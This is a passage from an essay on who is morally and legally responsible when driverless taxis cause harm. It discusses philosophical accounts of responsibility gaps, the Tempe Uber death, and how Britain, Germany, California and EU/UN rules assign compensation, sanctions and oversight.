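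This works fairly well in the case of the child's death. Her parents would receive money without having to prove fault, and the passenger would owe no more than any other passenger. But the parents would still not know why the taxi was going at 20 mph, and a levy would not require anyone to tell them.

The scheme also fits private owners better than taxi passengers, who choose neither the software nor its maintenance. If all operators' customers paid the same rate, customers of careful operators would subsidise careless operators. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would keep manufacturers liable in cases like the Ford Pinto. Ford knew the car had a serious defect but sold it anyway because it thought the repair too expensive. Someone would still have to investigate each death to find out whether it was such a case.

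### The people behind the machine

Nyholm looks instead for the people who direct the vehicle. A driverless car pursues goals and follows rules, but people set those goals and can stop or alter the car if they dislike how it drives. Nyholm compares this to a bank robbery in which a child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult who plans and supervises it is responsible. To find who is in the adult's position with a car, Nyholm would ask who can stop it, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands roughly how it works.

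In the child's death, these questions lead to the designers and managers, and partly to the road authority. The passenger only chose a destination.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees about who is responsible in such cases but rejects the idea that people and cars act together. Two people who go for a walk together each intend that *they* go for a walk, whereas two strangers who happen to walk side by side do not. A passenger intends to use the taxi to get home, and the taxi can do its job without intending anything about what the two of them do. Köhler regards the car as an instrument, much like a police dog. Trainers must train such dogs well enough for the work, make sure that handlers can control them, and warn of the dangers. Trainers who neglect these duties are responsible if the dog then bites a bystander.

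Köhler's account is the better of the two because it identifies much the same people without treating a taxi as somebody's colleague, and it gives a standard for judging them. The designers of the taxi that killed the child met that standard, so the parents can use Köhler's account to identify whom to question without concluding that those people are guilty.

Kiener (2025) argues that the problem is an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible when AI causes harm. This argument is more convincing for accountability than for culpability, because ten people may each owe a victim's parents an explanation even if none of them deserves blame. But each of the ten can also refer the parents to the other nine, which is the problem of many hands again.

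When nobody is clearly responsible for a harm, someone could volunteer to take responsibility. Nyholm and Lang, writing about medical software that nobody can fully explain, propose that the people involved take on some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. Google similarly accepted partial responsibility when one of its test cars hit a bus in California in February 2016. After the fatal Tesla crash three months later, however, Tesla insisted that the customer was always in control and responsible. Relying on volunteers is a weak solution because a company is likely to accept responsibility for a dented test car but not for a customer's death.

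### Whether a death without blame is a problem

When a bridge collapses although its engineers took every reasonable precaution, people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller (2016), who wrote about military robots, think the same reasoning applies to autonomous machines. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain the proposal, society has to reduce the total risk from a technology, minimise the risk to each person it affects, and set a tolerance level for failures that is as low as technically feasible. On this view, if society has done so, a death for which nobody is to blame is sad but leaves no moral problem.

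The child's death shows a problem with that standard. Driving at 10 mph was technically feasible, so on a strict reading the designers failed to meet it. If "feasible" allows for cost and delay, somebody has to decide how much delay is worth a small reduction in the risk to children, and engineers have no special authority to do so. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar objection, and note that courts hearing medical negligence cases have moved away from letting doctors alone define what is reasonable. The road authority's agreement gives the taxis' speed more legitimacy, provided the public could have challenged it.

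Minimising the risk to each person is the more important part of the proposal. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin likewise think driverless cars would raise a major ethical problem if they increased the danger to some identifiable group. A fleet that saved hundreds of motorists but hit more children than human drivers do would raise this problem.

Others deny the gap on more general grounds. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies. It probably can, but that does not show that it has already done so for the parents of a child killed by an automated vehicle this year. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Königs challenges people who worry about gaps to explain when they arise and why they are bad. The usual answer is that a company has less reason to look for dangers if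 it can escape blame by showing that nobody foresaw them.

John Danaher described a "retribution gap" in 2016. When someone dies, people want to punish somebody, but punishing a robot is pointless and perhaps no human deserves it. The child's parents are in this situation. Their anger does not show that anyone did wrong, however, and acting on it would mean punishing an innocent person.

Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet, and handing them to machines can spare people a heavy burden. A human driver who killed the child without fault would probably feel terrible for the rest of his life, and sparing people that is a real benefit of full automation. But the people who chose the speed in advance may never reconsider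 it if they feel none of that burden.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025), suggest that much of this debate repeats an older one about the significance of reactions such as resentment. On one view, responsibility consists in these reactions, so morality is missing something when anger has no target. On the other, resentment is appropriate only if someone was at fault, so the retribution gap is a problem of grief and public trust. The second view handles the child's death better because it does not require a culprit when nobody did wrong.

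Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps, because any harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real danger is a *control gap*, which exists when a machine's behaviour is riskier than is morally acceptable. On their view, we should ask whether it was acceptable for the taxi to pass parked cars at 20 mph. The answer does not depend on whether anyone died, so engineers can consider the question before a fatal crash.

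That makes it the most useful of these proposals for people who design or license vehicles. It does less for the parents, who are owed an explanation even if the risk was acceptable. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) partly addresses this by replacing the old concept with those of an epistemic responsibility gap, where people cannot tell who is responsible, and a control misalignment, where the wrong people have control. The taxi company could rule out the first by recording who chose the speed and why. It could rule out the second only if those people also had the proper authority to choose it.

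### The death in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg's death had little in common with the invented crash. One night in March 2018, an Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her, but Uber had not set it up to brake or to alert the distracted operator behind the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber and in 2020 charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

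The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in such a position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the automated system and the company behind it. She is usually the human nearest to the accident. She is easy to identify, and having a steering wheel or a button makes her seem to have been in charge.

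The operator in Tempe was partly to blame, because she could have braked if she had been watching the road. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object to blaming people who had no chance to intervene, so their objection does not clear her. But it does count against the job Uber gave her, which made her unbroken attention the only safeguard against rare failures.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the idea of tracking to look for more parties who may be responsible. The car's behaviour also depended on Uber's plan to test unfinished software on public roads, and on the Arizona authorities' wish to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it fair, at least provisionally, to attribute some culpability to both Uber and the authorities, and they hold that both owed Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation.

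Arizona was not wrong to want investment, and its authorities were at fault only if they allowed the tests without proper checks. The case against Uber is much stronger, because somebody there decided to do without automatic emergency braking and without an alert. Several people therefore probably deserved some of the blame for the Tempe crash, but prosecutors placed all of it on the person who was easiest to find.

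### Which gaps tracking and tracing close

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control to address all four gaps together. They argue that tracking draws attention to people whose goals shape a vehicle's behaviour from a distance, while tracing requires someone able to answer for that behaviour. The two conditions help much more with some gaps than with others.

The conditions for meaningful human control help most with active responsibility. A company that satisfies the strict form of the tracing condition already employs someone who meets almost all the requirements of active responsibility. But that person won't exist unless the company trains her, and it also has to protect her when she delays a profitable launch.

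She could also close most of the gap in moral accountability by telling the parents what the taxi detected, why it was going at 20 mph and what the alternative was. Tracing ensures that she is able to explain this, though the company's lawyers could still forbid her to.

She would be culpable if she had ignored repeated reports of near misses beside parked cars, because she would have had both foresight and control. If she and the designers were careful, tracing gives no grounds for blaming anyone, nor should it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues endorse the view that all four gaps must be avoided, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci more reasonably accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable.

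A harder case is one where several engineers each make a small, excusable mistake and the mistakes together kill someone. Unlike in the invented crash, something did go wrong, but each engineer's share of it is small. An officer whose job is to look for such combinations will make these deaths rarer but cannot rule them out.

The tracing condition helps least with public accountability. One qualified person anywhere in a vehicle's design or use can satisfy it, and that person may be a private employee with no duty to explain anything to the public. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that public officials must themselves be able and motivated to understand the system and explain it. In effect, this applies the tracing condition a second time, to the regulator. The official who agreed to 20 mph should be able to defend that speed before an elected council, using test data she has examined herself.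 The company can withhold the data unless the law entitles her to see them.

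## How the law assigns responsibility, and the legal conditions

The law where a driverless taxi operates determines whether the parents of a child it kills receive any money and whether an official may see the company's test data. Traffic law has traditionally relied on one person, the driver, who controls the car, pays for damage herself or through her insurer, can be punished by a court, and can drive more carefully afterwards. A country that allows cars without drivers has to assign each of these roles to someone else, though not necessarily all to the same body.

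### The driver the treaties require

Two treaties that set common rules for road traffic, signed in Geneva in 1949 and Vienna in 1968, require every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The Vienna Convention adds that the driver must always be in a position to carry out any manoeuvre required. This requires a person to have operational control, a condition no driverless taxi meets.

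The parties to the Vienna Convention have since amended it. Eight governments, including those of France, Sweden and Russia, proposed a new Article 34 bis for legal certainty (United Nations, 2020). Under the final text, the requirement for a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical regulations and with the country's own law on operating such vehicles (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS*, 2021). The amendment took effect on 14 July 2022, according to a Dutch government treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, 2021).

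"Deemed" means that the law treats something as true whether or not it is. The taxi still has no driver, and the article doesn't specify who takes over a driver's duties. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021) explains that each country is to make sure, through its own law, that somebody fulfils them. The treaty no longer requires a person to operate the vehicle, and it does not require tracking or tracing, in the Delft sense, instead, so a country could apparently comply by passing a short law about brakes and sensors.

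Nobody has amended the Geneva Convention. The Department for Transport saw no pressure from the convention's parties to amend it, and Britain's position is that both the Geneva and Vienna conventions were already flexible enough. The United States belongs to the Geneva Convention but not the Vienna Convention, so California's driverless taxis operate under a treaty that still requires a driver. Their operation shows how little the treaties now settle, so the answers have to come from national and state law.

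### Britain: two responsible companies

Britain has the most detailed statute of the four regimes compared here, UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024). The Act uses "control" only for control of a vehicle's motion, and it puts driverless cars under the heading "Road vehicles used without human control". The Delft philosophers would reject that heading, but the disagreement is largely about words, because the Act assigns much of what they call control under the name of responsibility.

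A minister may authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally, in stated places and circumstances, without anybody monitoring it so as to step in at once. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This is weaker than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's demand that a vehicle should always be able to comply with all the traffic rules. Ministers must also write a statement of safety principles, which aims to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that the roads as a whole become safer because of them.

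Two bodies share the driver's former duties:

- The *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the developer or manufacturer, has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal enough to deserve its authorisation. A public register must name it.
- The *licensed no-user-in-charge operator* has general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during a journey that has no driver.

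The self-driving entity and the operator must both be of good repute, financially sound and competent. One company may hold both roles. If two companies hold them, each has an incentive to blame the other. The Act partly addresses this by letting the minister penalise the self-driving entity for a car's infraction unless the operator's breach of its own duties "wholly" caused it. In Austin in January 2026, a remote assistant wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals. If this had happened in Britain, the assistant would have worked for the operator, but the entity would probably still be answerable because its software requested the information and acted on it without checking it.

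A vehicle commits an infraction when it does something that would be an offence if a person were in control of it. The Act assumes that nobody can prove anything about that imaginary person's state of mind, so speeding counts, but an offence that depends on the driver's intent generally does not. The minister can respond with an order to prevent similar infractions, a financial penalty, or an order to compensate road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance". A compensation order would suit an event like the San Francisco power cut.

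### Britain: honesty, insurance and the missing driver

The harshest penalties a licensed company is likely to face under the Act are for giving the minister false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholding such information when the law requires it. A company can commit the offence without knowing that the information is false. Its defence is to prove that it took all reasonable precautions, so deliberate ignorance does not protect it. The maximum prison sentence is five years, rising to 14 if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a type of dangerous incident, and an incident of that type then kills or seriously injures someone. These offences are aimed at documents like Cruise's first written crash report in 2023, which left out that its car had dragged a woman.

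A senior manager is also guilty of the company's offence if she consented to it or knowingly let it happen. The regulations may also require the company to nominate a person, with her agreement, to be responsible for what it tells the minister. She too is guilty unless she took all reasonable precautions. Investigators can demand interviews with staff who have no other connection with Britain, which would include remote assistants in the Philippines.

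The nominated person resembles the officer the tracing condition requires, but her legal duty is much narrower. She answers for the accuracy of information. That duty does not require her to predict how the car will behave beside a row of parked vehicles, or allow her to take it off the road. The Act requires the *company* to be competent, so there may be no single employee who understands the vehicle.

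Compensation follows an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that the insurer pays if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in a public place in Great Britain, and somebody suffers damage. Nobody has to prove negligence. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer, but the victim does not have to wait for the result.

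Hardly any of the 2024 Act was in operation in late 2026. Ministers published draft safety principles in June, but they cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a final version. Anthony Gold Solicitors report that the government plans to have the full regulations ready in late 2027. Only the permit scheme for automated passenger services started early, on 15 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* (2026) gives a maximum permit length of five years, with about 12 to 18 months for the first pilots.

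On 3 September, Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service without using the new scheme. The city licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel and stay legally responsible even while the software drives (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The service began with fewer than 20 cars (Business Standard, *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service with safety driver*). The day after the launch, no company in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process.

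Although a safety driver is easy to blame, having one may make it harder for an injured pedestrian to get compensation. Anthony Gold Solicitors point out that the 2018 Act covers only vehicles that nobody needs to monitor, and a safety driver's job is to monitor. The pedestrian might then have to prove that the driver was negligent or the software defective, whereas if an authorised driverless car had been involved, she would be entitled to payment from the insurer.

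### Germany: a keeper who pays and a supervisor who decides

Germany passed its law on driverless vehicles in 2021. According to *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026), a commercial service needs separate approvals for the vehicle and its operating area, registration for road use, and a passenger transport licence. In September 2026, most German projects were still tests or pilots. Waymo had just announced test drives in Munich and hoped to open a public service there in late 2027.

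Compensation was the easiest part to settle, because German law had never depended on the driver for it. Since long before automation, the Road Traffic Act has made a vehicle's *keeper* strictly liable for injuries that arise from its operation. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense and decides how to use it, which for a taxi fleet is normally the operating company. The keeper is excused only in cases of force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event such as a natural disaster. The law caps this liability. For deaths and injuries, the cap is €10 million per accident when an automated system was driving, twice the usual amount. The keeper must carry insurance that also covers the technical supervisor.

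The technical supervisor is a person who can remotely switch off a vehicle's driving system and approve manoeuvres. She does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. When a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must bring itself to a safe stop, propose a way to go on, and send her the data she needs to decide whether to approve it. If she orders a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the car must not carry it out and must remain in a safe state.

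This is close to the Delft team's example of staff who let a car cross a solid line to get round double-parked vehicles. German law requires a person to authorise each breach of a traffic rule, provided the car has time to stop and request authorisation. When a collision is unavoidable, the law requires the system to give human life the highest priority and forbids it to choose between people by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

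The supervisor has more legal authority than a Waymo assistant because she can stop the car as well as advise it. But her authority covers only individual vehicles, so she cannot rewrite the software or decide how many cars each supervisor must oversee. The 2021 law divides the remaining duties between the keeper, who must maintain the vehicles and ensure that they are supervised, and the manufacturer, who must assess the risks and secure the electronics against attack. A prosecutor seeking to charge someone after a death would still find the supervisor first, because hers is the only role that the law requires an individual to fill. Courts will need to ask what she could have done with the data and time she had.

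### California: notices, permits and ordinary lawsuits

Until recently, California's police could not ticket anyone when a driverless taxi made an illegal turn. Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has let them issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer or operator. Asche (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, gives illegal U-turns and ignored school bus signs as examples of violations. The law attaches no fine to a notice, but according to National Law Review, the Department of Motor Vehicles considers notices when deciding who may hold an operating permit.

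The same law lets emergency services directly influence the cars. Each car must carry a device through which police or firefighters can talk to a remote operator, and each company must run a dedicated emergency line. When officials close off an area, the company must be able to direct its cars out of it within two minutes. These duties address a problem seen during the San Francisco power cut, when emergency callers struggled to get through to Waymo.

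In April 2025 the department proposed new permit rules that would require a company to complete a set amount of testing at each stage before moving to the next. The rules would also let officials restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or weather conditions. Under the older rules, officials had few options between doing nothing and suspending the whole permit. A partial restriction is often a better response to a fault. For example, the department's freeway ban of November 2026 still allowed Waymo's cars on city streets, where there had been no sign of the same danger.

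California has no equivalent of the British insurer's automatic payment. A company needs more than $5 million in insurance cover for driverless testing, according to National Law Review, but it still has to be found liable. Victims can sue for negligence or argue that the product was defective. Since the state supreme court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a victim shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has had to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

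Congress has not filled the gap. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their vehicles are safe, but it would create no new liability rules. The bill passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 in February. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports that the full committee then passed a wider vehicle bill without major provisions on self-driving. In May, a different committee approved a framework for driverless trucks, 62 to 2, as part of a large transport bill. Wilson's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that campaigners were still petitioning House Democrats in mid-November to abandon the new transport bill.

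The SELF DRIVE Act could weaken California's powers if it passed as introduced. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) reports that the bill would ban state laws that prohibit automated driving systems "in whole or in part" and stop states from demanding crash data already reported to the federal government. Courts would have to decide whether the ban covered measures like November's freeway restriction. The data rule is worrying even if read narrowly, because state officials who had to request crash reports from the federal government would learn of a pattern later.

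### The European Union and the United Nations: approving the vehicle

The European Union approves types of vehicle, while member states decide how those vehicles may be used on their roads. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set the first common rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It covered services in a predefined area, trips along a fixed route, and automated parking. Manufacturers must document how they manage safety and report how their vehicles perform in use.

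The 2022 text forbids remote staff to drive. A remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary, or request that it move to a better place at up to 6 km/h after an emergency stop, but the driving system must do the driving. Tesla's practice of letting remote staff take the controls would not have complied with these rules.

A new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a victim can claim compensation from the developer of a driving system without proving negligence. The victim must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer also stays liable for defects it introduces through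 later updates.

Under the directive, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has chosen otherwise. This defence recalls Matthias's responsibility gap, because it means product liability may leave uncompensated some of the harms for which philosophers find it hardest to assign responsibility. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper has to pay for these harms anyway, which is a strong argument for keeping strict operator liability alongside product liability.

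In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted common requirements for automated driving systems, in two versions with different legal effects. Draft UN Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the European Union, and they will recognise each other's approvals of these systems. The second version is a template that the United States, China and Canada may choose whether to adopt, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object within the six months allowed by the formal notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had forecast that the rules would take effect within about a month.

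Manufacturers will have to submit to audits of their safety management, store data from the driving system and monitor their vehicles after sale. The benchmark is again a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves each manufacturer to explain how it has defined and applied that benchmark, and does not presume that any one method is best. This is understandable while the science is unsettled, but it lets a company partly choose the standard by which officials will judge it, and gives residents of the streets concerned no say in the choice.

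### One death under four regimes

In the invented crash discussed earlier, a driverless taxi passing parked cars at the 20 mph speed limit kills a child who runs out. The taxi's designers had rejected a speed of 10 mph, and the road authority had agreed. The table assumes that the child was six years old, that the company was honest with its regulators, and that Britain has brought its whole Act into force. The last row covers only the European Union's own rules, which also apply in Germany.

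| | Who pays the parents | Who faces punishment | Who can make the taxis slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The taxi's insurer | Probably nobody | The transport minister, on limited grounds |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer | Probably nobody | The authorities that approved the vehicle and its operating area |
| California | The companies, if the parents win or settle a lawsuit | Probably nobody | The Department of Motor Vehicles, or the federal regulator through a recall |
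| European Union | The manufacturer, if the taxi was defective | Probably nobody | The authority that approved the vehicle type |

The German parents have the strongest claim. The keeper is liable even though nobody made a mistake, and German law does not hold a child under ten responsible for an accident with a motor vehicle unless she acted deliberately, so her running out does not reduce the payment. In Britain, the insurer might argue that the child alone caused the accident, but the parents only need to show that the taxi partly caused it, and courts are reluctant to blame a child of six.

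In California the parents would probably have to hire a lawyer and argue that 20 mph was too fast. Under *Barker*, the company would need to prove that the benefits of that speed outweighed the danger to children. It might succeed, and then the parents could get nothing. Their prospects are also poor under the European directive alone, because the taxi did what it was supposed to do at a lawful speed.

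To defend the speed in a lawsuit, the Californian company would have to produce the documents that show who chose it and why. British and German parents might receive an insurance payment within months without ever learning that anyone had considered 10 mph. California's advantage is limited, though, because most lawsuits end in a settlement, often a confidential one.

Suppose that the taxis had recorded 40 near misses beside parked cars during testing, and that the company left them out of its safety submission. This would hardly change who pays, but it would completely change the prospects for punishment. In Britain, the company and the managers who consented would face the offence that carries up to 14 years in prison, because the missing reports would have revealed the danger that killed the child. German prosecutors could charge individual employees with negligent homicide. German criminal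 courts cannot convict the company, but it can be fined in other proceedings. California could suspend the company's permit, and federal prosecutors could act if the company had also misled national investigators. Cruise agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000 for the false report about its 2023 crash, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors.

### Paying, punishing and putting things right

Compensation, sanction and correction serve different purposes, and achieving one does not achieve the others. Compensation addresses the victim's loss. A sanction requires that somebody broke a duty. Correction is meant to prevent the same harm from happening again, and it may be necessary even when nobody did anything wrong.

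The law can provide compensation for victims without overseeing how automated cars drive, and the reverse. Under Britain's 2018 Act, insurers would pay the victims of self-driving cars, but for six years the law did not create a body responsible for how those cars drove or give ministers special powers to suspend them. If driverless taxis had arrived in that period, the Act would have settled who paid, and general rules written for human drivers and ordinary defects would have covered everything else. California's notices put a driverless taxi's illegal turn on the company's record, but a cyclist who fell while avoiding the taxi would still need to bring her own claim.

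Correction is the hardest of the three to secure in the honest version of the crash. A British minister can change or suspend an authorisation if the company agrees. The main grounds for acting without the company's agreement are that it breached a requirement, the vehicle committed an infraction, or the vehicle no longer drives safely and legally enough somewhere it is authorised to go. A lawful trip at 20 mph does not clearly meet any of these grounds. The minister could tighten the requirements for every company, or the road authority could lower the speed limit, but either would require reopening a decision that officials had already approved.

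Britain's Act creates inspectors who, like air accident investigators, investigate the causes of incidents and are forbidden to apportion blame. They could examine the choice of 20 mph even though nobody had broken a rule. Their findings would be influential, but somebody else would have to act on them.

### What the law has to provide

The comparison suggests five conditions for keeping a driverless service under meaningful human control. None of the four regimes fully meets them all.

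1. **A named body with knowledge and power.** The law should identify one company that answers for the vehicle's behaviour to the outside world, however it divides the work among its suppliers. Britain comes closest. But its nominated individual should answer for more than information. She should have to understand the known limits of each software release and be able to keep it off the road, as the tracing condition requires.

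2. **Prompt compensation without proof of fault.** The person who was hit should not have to find out which line of code or which employee caused the crash. Germany's keeper and Britain's insurer both meet this condition. The companies can argue among themselves afterwards about who bears the final cost.

3. **Disclosure to victims as well as officials.** Regulators need test results, near misses and records of remote assistance, with serious penalties for hiding them. The people harmed need an explanation too. The British Act makes it an offence for officials to pass on much of what they collect unless some law permits it, and it generally protects companies' commercial interests. A legal right to the vehicle's record of the crash, and to the reasons for the relevant design choice, would close much of the gap in moral accountability.

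4. **Authority to suspend on suspicion.** An official should be able to restrict the cars before anyone has found the cause of a fault. A British minister can suspend an authorisation while making enquiries, and the suspension takes effect as soon as the company receives notice. Partial restrictions like California's freeway ban are valuable because officials will hesitate less to use a measure that leaves most of a service running.

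5. **A public say in how the cars drive.** Engineers and officials should not settle the balance between a child's safety and everybody else's journey time in private. Britain's Parliament must approve the first statement of safety principles, and ministers must consult groups that represent road users. Any such statement will be too general to choose between 10 and 20 mph on a particular street.

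Local government has little power over those choices, though it is the obvious place to make them. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the national government grants permits for driverless services, while Transport for London, which licenses the city's ordinary taxis, can only give or refuse consent. Transport for London has no say in whether companies may test their cars on the city's streets. The committee wants the permit power transferred to Transport for London. It also doubts that safety results from American cities will hold in London.

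The committee is right that one vote before launch is not enough. Conditions change after a service begins, and a city that discovers a problem should not have to wait for the permit to expire. But giving every city its own driving code would create a new danger, because engineers would have to test each software release against dozens of sets of rules. It would be sensible for national law to set the rules for manoeuvres and for cities to decide where, when and how fast the cars may go. Software can reliably follow a lower speed limit or a street closure, and residents can tell whether it does.

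### Whether naming a liable party creates control

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that legal responsibility has nothing to do with control and is what remains once control has gone. Parliament can name a company as responsible, and the company can pay every claim on time, while nobody understands what its cars will do next. Article 34 bis goes further by treating a driverless car as if it had a driver.

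The objection is correct about liability by itself. Suppose that slowing down beside parked cars would prevent two serious injuries a year, each costing the insurer £1 million, but would cost the company £5 million in lost rides. A company that looked only at its accounts would keep its speed and accept the £2 million in injury costs. It would be an identifiable and solvent defendant, but its cars would still fail to respond to a weighty human reason. Raising the damages would change the result in this example, but it would not give anyone the knowledge to notice a danger that had not yet led to any claims.

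Liability can nonetheless push people to acquire that knowledge. An insurer that expects to pay claims will want to see test results before it sets a premium. The British offence of misleading the minister puts similar pressure on managers, since ignorance protects them only if they took every reasonable precaution against it. These incentives make it more likely, though not certain, that an employer will have a competent person and listen to her. But a law that threatened her with prison without giving her authority over the cars would turn her into another moral crumple zone.

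Law can require control directly, which is the better answer to the sceptic. California's two-minute rule requires that people be able to move the taxis, regardless of who would be liable if one blocked a fire engine, and an official can test this by closing a street and timing the response. Legislators could write similar duties for other parts of the Delft account. An operator might have to show that its responsible officer can halt the fleet within minutes, predict how a new release will behave in scenes she has not seen before, and receive a school's complaint the same day. A company could fail any of these tests before anyone was hurt, and an official with the authority to suspend it could then keep its cars off the road until it passed.
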